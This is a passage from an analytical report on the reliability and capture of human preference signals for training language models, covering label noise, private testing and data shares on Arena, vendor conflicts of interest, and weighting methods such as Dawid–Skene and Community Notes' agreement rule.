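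Those voters were clearly wrong, but two examples can't support a figure for 500 votes. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew which answer had won, or how it counted ties. It also sells expert labels, so it benefits if developers stop trusting free ones.

The 52% disagreement rate is suspiciously high. Two people who each chose an answer by tossing a coin would disagree half the time, so a rate of 52% would mean that the votes contained no useful information. That would be hard to explain, because voters consistently preferred GPT-4-Turbo to weaker models. Surge may have picked unusually close or difficult contests, or counted a disagreement whenever its judges considered both answers bad. Until Surge publishes its method, the 52% is better treated as a vendor's complaint than as an error rate for Arena.

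### What wrong labels cost in training

The damage from wrong labels depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose careful judges would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, but labellers reverse a random quarter of the labels. A then wins 70% of the comparisons (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's lead in score shrinks from about 2.2 to 0.85, but A stays ahead.

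If labellers instead get every label wrong on one type of question that makes up a quarter of the data, the overall error rate is again 25%, but the reward model learns to rank the answers to those questions in the wrong order.

Random errors may explain why Snow and colleagues could train a program on cheap crowd labels. The program, trained on 100 headlines, predicted a headline's emotions from its individual words. When it learned from one worker's rating per headline for each emotion, its predictions for new headlines correlated at 0.14 with expert ratings, compared with 0.12 when it learned from a single expert. Averaging ten workers' ratings raised the correlation to 0.19. Snow and colleagues suggest that the single expert's labels produced worse results because one person's habits affected every label, whereas several workers had contributed to each crowd-labelled set. This is a rare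 direct comparison of crowd and expert labels in training, but the program was far simpler than a language model and predicted poorly with any of the labels.

In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how many preference labels are wrong. They used eight highly ranked reward models to check the hired workers' comparisons in HH-RLHF, a dataset Anthropic published in 2022. On 7% of the pairs, none of the models agreed with the worker, and on another 19%, only one to three did. Together, these two groups made up 39% of the pairs about harmlessness and 21% of those about helpfulness.

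Reward models can be wrong, so agreement with them is an imperfect test of whether a worker was right. The eight models disagreed with each other on 56% of the pairs, so in many of the doubtful cases they did not clearly contradict the worker. Yeh and colleagues then had three people re-examine 160 pairs, this time with the option of calling both answers good or both bad.

Some of the original labels were obvious mistakes. When a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, one worker preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. Of the pairs where all eight models and most of the new judges rejected the original label, 64% were plain errors like this. On harmlessness, the problem was often that both answers were bad, for instance because both gave harmful advice, and the worker had no way to record that.

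Yeh and colleagues then reversed the labels that all eight models rejected and removed the harmlessness pairs where only one to three models agreed with the label. A model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of the time against one trained on the original data. This suggests the bad labels had done harm, but the size of the gain is doubtful because the comparison used only 100 prompts. AI models also decided which labels to change, and GPT-4o judged the result, so the cleaning may partly have replaced human preferences with those that AI models share.

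*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses tasks with known correct answers, including school mathematics problems and database queries. The researchers created unreliable supervision by having a small language model write the example answers and make the comparisons used to train a larger one. The larger model first learned to imitate the examples and became more accurate than the small model. Further training with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on the small model's comparisons added little or nothing, and sometimes made the larger model worse. The same training helped when the comparisons were always correct.

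The cause seems to be the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. A weak penalty worked best with correct labels, because it let the model change enough to unlearn the mistakes in its examples. When the labels were unreliable, a weak penalty also let the model learn the labellers' errors. A strong penalty prevented this but kept the model from improving much.

Ye and colleagues found a better use for the same comparisons. Models trained on one half of the examples wrote new answers for the other half, and each new answer replaced the old one if a labeller preferred it. They then trained a fresh model on the improved examples. This beat DPO in all four settings they tested with small-model supervision, so even unreliable comparisons contained useful information.

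In a repeat of the test, people made the comparisons, with between 30 seconds and a minute for each. Refining the examples beat DPO again. With a weak penalty, DPO improved the model quickly at first and then stalled. But the results most resembled those of the earlier tests with correct comparisons, which suggests that hurried workers could still judge these everyday requests fairly well. The evidence that preference training fails is therefore stronger when the mistakes come from a small model than when they come from people. The experiments also covered only DPO, not reinforcement learning with a separate reward model.

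## Capture of the signal by interested parties

A company can seek a high rank on Arena without rigging votes, because the site's rules let it test many unreleased versions of a model, publish only the best one and study what voters asked. Capture is influence gained through permitted methods like these. Expert labels can be captured in other ways, because somebody pays the experts, chooses them and writes their instructions.

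| | Votes on Arena | Expert labels from a vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Investors and, since late 2025, customers that include AI companies | The developer |
| Who writes the rules? | Arena | The developer and the vendor |
| Who picks the judges? | No one, since anyone may vote | Usually the vendor |
| Who sees the data? | Arena and, in part, developers and the public | The developer and the vendor |
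| Who would notice a problem? | Outside researchers, if they can get enough data | Mostly staff of the two companies |

When a developer buys labels for its own model, it makes most of these decisions itself as part of ordinary management. Capture matters more when others rely on the signal, such as customers who choose a model by its rank or a rival that buys labels from the same vendor. Most of the known cases therefore concern rankings, tests and contracts rather than training itself.

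### Private tests on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited Arena using records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company with models on the ranking. They started the study after noticing that one of Cohere's open models appeared in fewer contests than its commercial rivals. When they asked Arena about this in November 2024, they learned that some companies were testing several unreleased versions of a model at once.

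Arena's public data leave out these private contests. To find the hidden models, the researchers recorded about 5,800 live contests between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, all in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for models that read images. The researchers found none from universities. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* adds that Meta made one model public after the 27 private tests, and that it took second place.

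These counts are estimates, because a model can misidentify its developer. The three months also included Meta's preparations for a major launch, so other companies may test as heavily before their own launches.

Singh and colleagues call this an unstated policy that favoured a few providers. Arena replies that it published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any provider may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that large companies submit more because they build more. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

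The charge of favouritism is weaker than the charge of poor disclosure. Arena promises in its reply that a future policy will "explicitly state" that every provider may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy did not. A small laboratory could have read the old rules without learning that it, like Meta, was allowed to test several versions.

### Why the best of many tries scores too high

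Suppose a model deserves a score of 1200, but luck in the voting makes its measured score either 1190 or 1210, with equal probability. A company that tests it once gets 1200 on average. If the company tests two identical copies and publishes the better result, it gets 1190 only when both copies are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so its published score averages 1205. With five copies the average is about 1209, although the model is no better.

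Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting the same small Cohere model twice, under different names and without telling Arena. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four models from other companies in between. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena objects that the scores of the identical copies, 1069 and 1052, do not really differ because their margins of error overlap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose between the copies will still publish the higher score without showing readers of the ranking the lower one.

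Arena has the better argument about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a family of models with an average score of 1200 and measured how far the best score rose as the number of tests grew. They report the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, Arena replies that the gain depends entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. Arena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real votes, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

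On Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of its contests, while one with an 11-point lead should win just under 52%. But Arena's 11-point figure depends on the number of votes. If errors are normally distributed, the gain from luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the votes per version and grows only slowly with the number of versions. Scaling Arena's 11 points by these rules gives the following gains.

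| Identical versions tested | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Gain with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 points | 5 points |
| 10 | 8 | 13 |
| 27 | 10 | 17 |
| 50 | 11 | 19 |

The column for 1,000 votes matters because that is the minimum for a private test under Arena's current rules. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which sets out those rules, says most tests collect more. A gain of 10 to 17 points could move a model past several close rivals, but it won't move a weak model to the top.

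Companies test versions that differ from one another, so the best measured score reflects real differences as well as luck. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 5. The best measured score will be about 22 points above the average. About 18 of those points reflect voters' actual preference for that version, and only 4 or 5 are luck. Arena argues that the purpose of a benchmark is to help a company find its best model.

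This is reasonable if voters' preferences are what the company and its customers care about. But the 18 points may come from longer answers or a more cheerful tone, as in the Llama 4 version that Meta tuned for Arena's voters. Picking one of 27 versions by its votes is a mild form of training on votes, even if the company never trains a reward model on them. Singh and colleagues' simulation mixed this effect with luck, which is why its figures are much larger than Arena's.

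### Whether fresh votes remove the error

Arena also points out that a released model keeps collecting votes, so the effect of a lucky start fades. How quickly it fades depends on whether Arena keeps counting the old votes. If it counts only votes cast after the release, the error from choosing the luckiest version disappears at once, though the new score will be imprecise at first. If it pools the old and new votes, an 11-point error after 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 points after 3,000 new votes and to 1 point after 30,000 new votes.

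In its reply, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena would mark the score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Under its current rules, Arena marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has enough fresh votes. This deals with most of the statistical problem, but it can't undo the publicity, because companies advertise their rank on launch day, when the score is least reliable.

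Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further, by publishing the score of every version tested, with no option to withdraw one, and by limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. The current rules still let a company test several versions, receive the results privately, and withdraw a model during testing. An outsider who sees a new model near the top therefore can't tell whether it was the only version tested or the best of 30.

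### Who gets the data

Private tests also give a company data. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's computers has to ask Arena for a share. Under an earlier set of rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, a provider that completed a private test received the model's rating and up to 20% of the votes.

That share can be useful for training. If 27 versions each collected 1,000 votes, 20% would come to 5,400 preference pairs, not far below the 7,118 in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, and the company would pay no labellers. Singh and colleagues also found that Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it went from one version on the site to three.

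*The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, based on how often their models appeared in contests. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%, which is 68 times the combined share of the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of contests, while no model from Reka, a start-up, exceeded 3.3%.

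In its reply, Arena accuses Singh and colleagues of undercounting open models, which it puts at 40.9% of contests, not 8.8%. The two sides differ mainly on what counts as an open model. The researchers give 8.9% for models whose developers publish everything needed to rebuild them, and another 29.7% for models such as Llama, which anyone can download but not rebuild. Together that is 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. The disagreement does not affect the large shares of OpenAI and Google.

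Arena acknowledges that it shows the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use. Arena (2026) says in its updated policy that it gives public models roughly equal chances of being shown, with extra contests for new and leading ones, and reweights the votes to keep scores unbiased. Reweighting can correct a score but not the distribution of data, since the developer of a model that appears in more contests still receives more prompts.

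The prompts have lasting value because people ask the same questions again. Among 197,217 single questions that Cohere received between November 2024 and April 2025, about a fifth were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the questions from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A company with a large sample of one month's questions therefore already has some of the questions its models will be tested on the next month.

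### What training on the data does

To measure the advantage, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model to imitate written answers. Each copy's training set had about 166,000 examples, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena contests. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions collected from Arena's users. GPT-4o judged the answers.

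| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues report the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% gain. The copies did not improve on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, so they had become better at Arena's kind of question without learning more about the world.

Arena replies that the experiment used a fixed benchmark with an AI judge and no human votes, so it did not measure gains on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose Arena-Hard because its results have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's ranking. But that figure comes from comparing existing models and may not hold for a model trained on the same kind of question. Wang and colleagues' work on forum votes also found that GPT-4 and Arena's voters both prefer long, formatted answers, so a model could score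 well with an AI judge because of length and formatting, even if its answers were no better.

Another problem is that the copies learned from the answers in the Arena data as well as the questions. If stronger models wrote many of those answers, part of the gain came from imitating those models and could have come from any collection of their writing. The experiment is good evidence that Arena's data help with Arena-like questions, but it doesn't support a forecast that a company could double its win rate among real voters. It also didn't train a model on the votes, so it can't show how much a reward model would gain from them.

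Arena's operators don't regard such tuning as a fault. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing and data help models suit millions of people's preferences, ["that's a positive thing"]. But those preferences are the preferences of Arena's visitors, and a developer whose customers are hospitals or law firms may want something different.

### Retired models

Arena also decides which models stay in its contests. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, while Arena's published code listed only 47 as retired. Arena had retired 89% of fully open models, 88% of other downloadable models and 80% of commercial models.

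A model that stops competing keeps a score from when people asked different questions. The share of English prompts fell from over 80% in 2023 to nearly half by January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but retired early would have a score based mostly on English prompts, and its old results would still affect the scores of every model it had been compared with. In a simulation with four invented models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the order of all the others.

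The simulation shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that it has distorted the real ranking. The gap between 80% and 89% is also modest, and some of it may be because open models tend to be older or weaker. Arena has since started publishing a list of retired models, the easiest of the changes Singh and colleagues proposed.

### Arena's customers in 2026

When these disputes began, Arena was a university project. In 2025, LMArena announced plans to become a company, writing that it had not fully worked out a business model but that AI companies wanted "neutral and reliable evaluation services". It began selling these services that September. *AI Evaluations* lists businesses, AI laboratories and developers as the customers for LMArena's analyses of users' feedback.

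The chief executive, Angelopoulos, announced in *$100M in eight months* that by June 2026 the service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. The rate had been $30 million around the start of the year. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use and have not committed to regular payments. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

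The companies at the top of Arena's ranking are also among its customers. Bond issuers also pay the agencies that rate them, and critics blamed that arrangement for some of the inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Arena has a strong reason to resist pressure, because customers have little use for an evaluation they suspect is for sale. But it also has a reason to avoid annoying a laboratory that could soon stop buying. Arena doesn't publish how much of its revenue comes from AI laboratories, so outsiders can't judge how strong the second reason is.

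Arena's investors create a further conflict of interest. Lightspeed, which has also invested in Anthropic, and Khosla Ventures, an early investor in OpenAI, led the October round. Alongside the funding, Arena released a ranking of how well models stick to what users asked and report their work honestly. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, several OpenAI models were near the top, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth. The report also quotes Arena as saying that the world needs a neutral third party. There is no evidence that any customer or investor has changed a score, but Arena is now asking the public to trust its neutrality when it can no longer say that it has nothing to sell.

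It is hard to establish how many votes Arena has collected. Angelopoulos gives more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations. Constantin, writing in the same month, gives more than 10 million evaluations, and Contrary Research gives 3.5 million votes as of September 2025. Growth can't easily explain a rise from 3.5 to 82 million in nine months. The totals may cover different things, such as text contests alone or every kind of vote on the site, and Constantin may have confused evaluations with Arena's 10 million monthly visitors. Angelopoulos's total is first-hand, but Angelopoulos doesn't define what it counts. The number of votes on a particular model is more useful than the total for judging that model's score.

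### A few authors of instructions

When experts provide the labels, whoever writes their instructions may have the most influence. NVIDIA's rule for HelpSteer3, that the shorter of two otherwise equal answers should win, shows how much one sentence of instructions can affect the labels.

Suppose half of 6,400 raters like short answers and half like long ones. On pairs that differ only in length, their labels would split evenly, and a reward model would learn no preference. If a rule favouring short answers made the shorter one win 90% of the time, the model would score it about 2.2 higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. To get the same result by bribery, someone would have to bribe 2,560 of the raters who like long answers.

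Rules about length matter because raters often disagree about it. Instructions can also settle more important questions, such as which qualities raters should put first. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told its contractors to prioritise helpfulness when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. The same contractor could therefore correctly prefer one answer under the first instruction and the other under the second.

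Agreement checks don't catch a biased rule, because agreement rises when everyone follows it. A better check is to show a sample of pairs to equally qualified people who haven't read the instructions. Where their choices differ from the official labels, the difference comes from the instructions, and the developer can decide whether it is intended. Publishing the instructions, as NVIDIA has done, lets outsiders make the same comparison.

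NVIDIA had a sensible reason to discourage padding. But a company that sells a medical product could instruct doctors to favour answers that recommend "an approved device" over a change of diet, and even careful, honest doctors who followed those instructions would produce slanted labels.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest sellers of labelled data, and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* notes that the price valued the whole company at $29 billion. Scale AI had been working for several of Meta's rivals.

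Reuters reported within days that Google, then Scale AI's largest customer, planned to end most of its work with the company. OpenAI also said it was winding down its contracts, though it had begun to do so before the deal. Scale AI said it remained independent and would not share one customer's data with another.

The customers worried mainly about secrecy. A developer's instructions and prompts reveal what its next model is meant to do and where the current one fails. Meta could learn this without changing any labels, though there is no public evidence that it did.

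A vendor's owner could in principle also bias the labels, and this would be harder to detect than one rater's dishonesty. Agreement checks compare raters with each other, but the vendor selects and trains them all. If it changed the hiring test or the training course, everyone's labels would shift together and agreement would stay high. A developer can guard against this by sending some of the same pairs to a second vendor.

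Scale AI also ranks AI developers' models. Three months after the deal, it launched SEAL Showdown, a ranking based on unpaid votes from people in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). Because an AI developer owns half of Scale AI, that developer may have an interest in both crowd votes and expert judgements.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

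FrontierMath is a test of advanced mathematics that the research group Epoch AI released in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote its problems. OpenAI had paid for the test, but Epoch did not disclose this until December, on the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, up from less than 2% for earlier models.

Epoch later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to most of the solutions. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier and that it should have insisted on more openness, since some of the mathematicians had not known who was paying. It also planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems.

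The public version of o3 solved about 10% of the problems when Epoch tested it the following April. This doesn't prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the public version was a different model from the one announced, Epoch had changed the set of problems, and OpenAI may have given the announced model more computing time.

The case concerns a test, not training labels. OpenAI's funding gave it early access, much as private testing on Arena does for AI developers, but a sponsor couldn't change the answers because they were facts. Labels for tone or medical judgement have no such fixed answers, so a sponsor who chose the experts or their instructions could have more influence over them.

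### Conflicts of interest on medical panels

Scale AI and FrontierMath are single cases, and neither measures how far money changes an expert's judgement. Medicine has better evidence, because researchers can compare the votes and recommendations of experts who declare payments from drug companies with those of experts who don't.

A systematic review in the *BMJ* by Nejstgaard and colleagues (2020) combined studies of treatment guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and review articles. Documents whose authors had financial conflicts were 26% more likely to favour the drug or device (margin of error 9% to 44%). The estimate for guidelines alone was also 26%, but it was based on so few studies that the true effect could be zero.

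*Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) studied 1,379 experts who voted on drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration between 1997 and 2011. Experts with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had odds of voting for it about 1.5 times as high as experts without ties. For those who sat on an advisory board for that company alone, the odds were about five times as high. If experts without ties had a 50% chance of voting in favour, the chances for these two groups would be 60% and 83%. Experts who also had ties to competing companies showed no clear bias.

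Companies may hire experts who already like their products, so money may not explain all of these differences. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing judges, since the panel leans towards the company either way. The finding about competing ties is more encouraging. If it carries over to AI, a labeller or vendor that works for several developers should be safer than one that depends on a single developer. Scale AI's departing customers seem to have seen it the same way.

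These experts judged drugs, and nobody has published a similar comparison for people who label AI answers. If, for example, the share of labellers' votes for the favoured answers rose from 50% to 60% on one kind of question, the Bradley–Terry formula would give those answers a score lead of 0.4. A drug committee votes only once, but training would keep pushing a model towards those answers.

### Cost, visibility and reversibility

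Private testing is a cheap way to influence a crowd ranking, because the developer pays to run its models but not for the votes. Huang and colleagues estimate that covert vote rigging could cost tens of thousands of dollars on a well-defended site. Influencing experts can be cheaper still for someone who already writes their instructions, but an outsider may have to fund the whole project or buy into the vendor to gain that role.

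Influence over experts is also harder to see than influence over crowd votes. Singh and colleagues exposed private testing on Arena by recording a few thousand contests that anyone could have watched. Outsiders cannot observe a private labelling contract between a developer and its vendor in this way. The public learned who funded FrontierMath because Epoch disclosed it, and learned of Meta's stake in Scale AI because the deal was too large to hide.

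The guess that experts are easier to capture than crowds remains untested. The best-documented example of capture involves votes on Arena, which may count against the guess or may only mean that Arena is easier to study. For expert labels in AI, the evidence consists of case reports and an analogy with medicine, with no measured rate of capture.

New votes on Arena undo some of the damage by gradually correcting lucky scores, but companies don't have to return the prompts and votes they have collected. Expert labels have no similar correction. A developer that discovers a slanted instruction can rewrite it in an afternoon, but it must then pay to have the affected labels redone, which may take months. The reward model and the models that learned from it will keep applying the old rule until the developer retrains them too.

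## Designs that combine votes with expert judgement

A developer can combine cheap votes with more expensive expert judgement by giving reliable voters more weight, requiring agreement between people who usually disagree, having experts check a sample of the votes, or sending experts only the hard cases. These designs all start with votes already cast, so they work best on a site that hides scores, shows answers in random order and keeps out bots. Developers can also combine these designs with style control.

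### The Dawid–Skene method

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts that Dawid and Skene proposed a way in 1979 to estimate patients' true answers from records that sometimes conflicted. Their method estimates, without an answer key, how reliable each judge is. It gives more weight to judges who usually agree with the others, uses those weights to improve its estimates of the right answers, and repeats the process.

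*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a simple version in which each voter has a single accuracy. Suppose three voters compare four pairs of answers, A and B, and voter 1 skips the last pair.

| Pair | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Chance that A is better, from vote shares | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | 100% | 91% |
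| 2 | A | A | B | 67% | 88% |
| 3 | B | B | A | 33% | 12% |
| 4 | – | A | B | 50% | 67% |

The method starts with the vote shares. It then sets each voter's accuracy to the average chance that their choices were right, which gives 78% for voter 1, 71% for voter 2 and 54% for voter 3. These accuracies correspond to odds of about 3.5, 2.4 and 1.2 to 1 that a choice is right. For each pair, the method multiplies the odds of everyone who chose A and divides by the odds of everyone who chose B. On pair 4, the result is about 2 to 1 in favour of A, or 67%, so the method breaks the tie in favour of voter 2's choice.

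Further rounds push the estimated accuracy of voters 1 and 2 up to 100% and that of voter 3 down to 25%, but four pairs are far too few to justify such extreme estimates. With hundreds of votes per person, the estimates are more sensible. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) sets out the full method, which gives each voter a table of error rates instead of one accuracy, so it can allow for someone who calls too many pairs a tie.

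### Reliability weights in training

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern's *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), an early attempt to train AI agents this way, used a related method on simulated robots learning to walk and run. The method calculates all the weights at once from how often each pair of voters agrees. The weighted labels were more accurate than a majority vote in about 90% of the simulated crowds, usually by less than 4 percentage points. The advantage was greatest when some voters were much more accurate than others. But the voters were simulated too, and each had to judge every pair of behaviours, whereas real chatbot users never judge every pair of responses.

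Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, a method first called Latent Collective Preference Optimization, avoid the need for several votes per pair by using the model in training as another judge. For each label they calculate

confidence = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − r))

where r is the labeller's estimated reliability and p is the probability, according to the model, that the label is right. If r is 0.9 and the model has no opinion (p = 0.5), the confidence is 90%. If the model strongly disagrees (p = 0.02), it falls to 16%, and training then pushes mostly towards the answer that the labeller rejected. The labeller's new reliability is the average confidence in all their labels.

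This raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with DPO from 28.5% to 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a test that uses an AI judge and corrects for length. With other starting values for r, the win rate was only about 31%, so the 7-point gain depends on choosing that value well. The datasets in the main experiments didn't record who gave each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as the work of one person. The results support doubting individual labels, but the experiments couldn't test whether it helps to tell good labellers from bad ones.

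Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They ran the full Dawid–Skene method on MultiPref, with about 10,500 pairs and 227 labellers, then gave pairs more weight in training when reliable labellers agreed. With DPO, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard. A Qwen model improved slightly on AlpacaEval 2 and got slightly worse on Arena-Hard.

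Some of this gain may have come from training on fewer doubtful pairs. The method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary averaging, and Huang and colleagues left ties out of training. They also report gains on HelpSteer2, but that dataset doesn't identify its raters, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were one person. Those gains are therefore weak evidence that the method can find reliable people.

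### Filtering users by attentiveness

Most chatbot users vote on questions that nobody else has asked, so a company can't compare their votes directly. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest showing each user answers from two models, one known to be better than the other. Someone who reads carefully should choose the better model's answer more often than someone who clicks at random. In their formula,

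chance of choosing the better model = 1/2 + a × (m − 1/2)

where a is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1, and m is how often a fully attentive user would choose the better model. If m is 0.74, a fully attentive user should choose it in 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 in about 27. The company estimates each user's attentiveness from their record and trains only on votes from users who score well.

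In simulations with 400 users and 50 votes each, keeping the top 80% of users raised the trained model's win rate over its starting point by 1 to 6 percentage points. When the two models were equally good, filtering had no effect, because careful and careless users both chose each model half the time. The simulations used a reward model in place of attentive users, so they don't show whether the formula's assumptions hold for real users.

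Cai and Li propose estimating m from a few dozen comparisons labelled by engineers or language experts. These few labels strongly affect the attentiveness scores. With 30 comparisons, an estimate of 0.74 has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. A user who chooses the better model 62% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5 if m is 0.74, but 1 if m is 0.62. The formula also treats as careless a user who has good reason to prefer the weaker model, perhaps because its answers are shorter.

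### When most voters share an error

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the Dawid–Skene method assumes voters err independently and behave the same way throughout. This matters in the table of three voters, where voters 1 and 2 may have agreed because both were right, or because long answers fooled them both while voter 3 checked the facts. The votes are identical in both cases, so no calculation based on them alone can distinguish the two.

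In the second case, weighting makes the result worse. Suppose 60 of 100 voters always choose the longer answer and the other 40 always choose the correct one. The longer answer is wrong in a fifth of pairs, and in those pairs a plain count favours it by only 60 to 40. The Dawid–Skene method estimates that the 60 are almost always right and the 40 are right 80% of the time, so it assigns the wrong answer a probability close to 1.

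People who vote together also gain weight, because each appears to confirm the others. Chhan and colleagues state that their method needs a majority with the right goal. RE-PO has a similar weakness, because it will give more weight to labels that reward flattery if the starting model already favours it. The attentiveness filter would count a taste for flattery as careful reading if the "better" model were also the more flattering one.

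The Dawid–Skene method calculates voters' weights from the votes themselves, which makes it harder to favour particular voters. But it gives the most influence to the largest group that votes alike. The other methods give influence to whoever supplies the starting model or decides which of two models is better. A developer can instead measure voters' reliability on pairs that experts have already judged. A mistaken majority then no longer determines the weights, but whoever chooses the experts decides which voters count.

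### Agreement between opposing groups

In Community Notes, on the social network X, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). To prevent any one group from deciding the result, X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Expert judgement enters indirectly, because contributors often cite professional fact-checkers, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026).

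Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the central formula:

rating ≈ baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The system infers viewpoints from the ratings alone, by finding the numbers that best reproduce them. The viewpoint usually turns out to be political. To score a note, the system in effect plots the note's ratings against the raters' viewpoints and draws a straight line through them. The slope is the note's own viewpoint, and the line's height at the middle of the range of viewpoints, minus the baseline, is the note's helpfulness. A note needs a helpfulness of about 0.40 to appear.

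Suppose 90 left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −0.5, 10 right-leaning raters have one of 0.5, and the baseline is 0.25.

| | Left's average rating | Right's average rating | Average of all 100 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Note 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.35 |

Note 2 wins an ordinary vote, but only note 1 appears. The real system also pulls its estimates towards zero, so a handful of ratings can't produce an extreme score.

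The notes that appear seem good. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the system at SpaceXAI, cite two studies by other researchers. One found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, and the other found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Neither study shows how much the agreement rule improves on an ordinary vote. Measuring that would require comparing the notes that each would select.

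The drawbacks of Community Notes include slowness and low coverage. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 8.3% of notes submitted up to January 2025 reached the public, after an average of 26 hours. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites a median delay of 18 hours, by which time most reposting is over. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found that no note had reached the threshold in 42 of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes. Agreement can also be temporary. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30% of the notes displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 later disappeared.

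A developer collecting training labels can wait a day, so the delay matters less than on X. Low coverage is a bigger problem, because the pairs that remain would come mostly from popular subjects and widely spoken languages. A developer who assigns raters to pairs may partly avoid this problem. In simulations by Truong and colleagues, the formula missed about 1% of helpful notes when every rater judged every note, but over 40% when ratings were as unevenly spread as on X.

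### Organised raters and AI writers

Selvam and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes, found that small organised groups could sometimes raise a weak note's score above the threshold when the central formula was the only safeguard. X has other safeguards, and it added another in response to this work. X now recalculates each note's score using only ratings that it requested from contributors, and withholds the note if the two scores differ too much. Organisers can't choose whom X asks, so they would need many more accounts.

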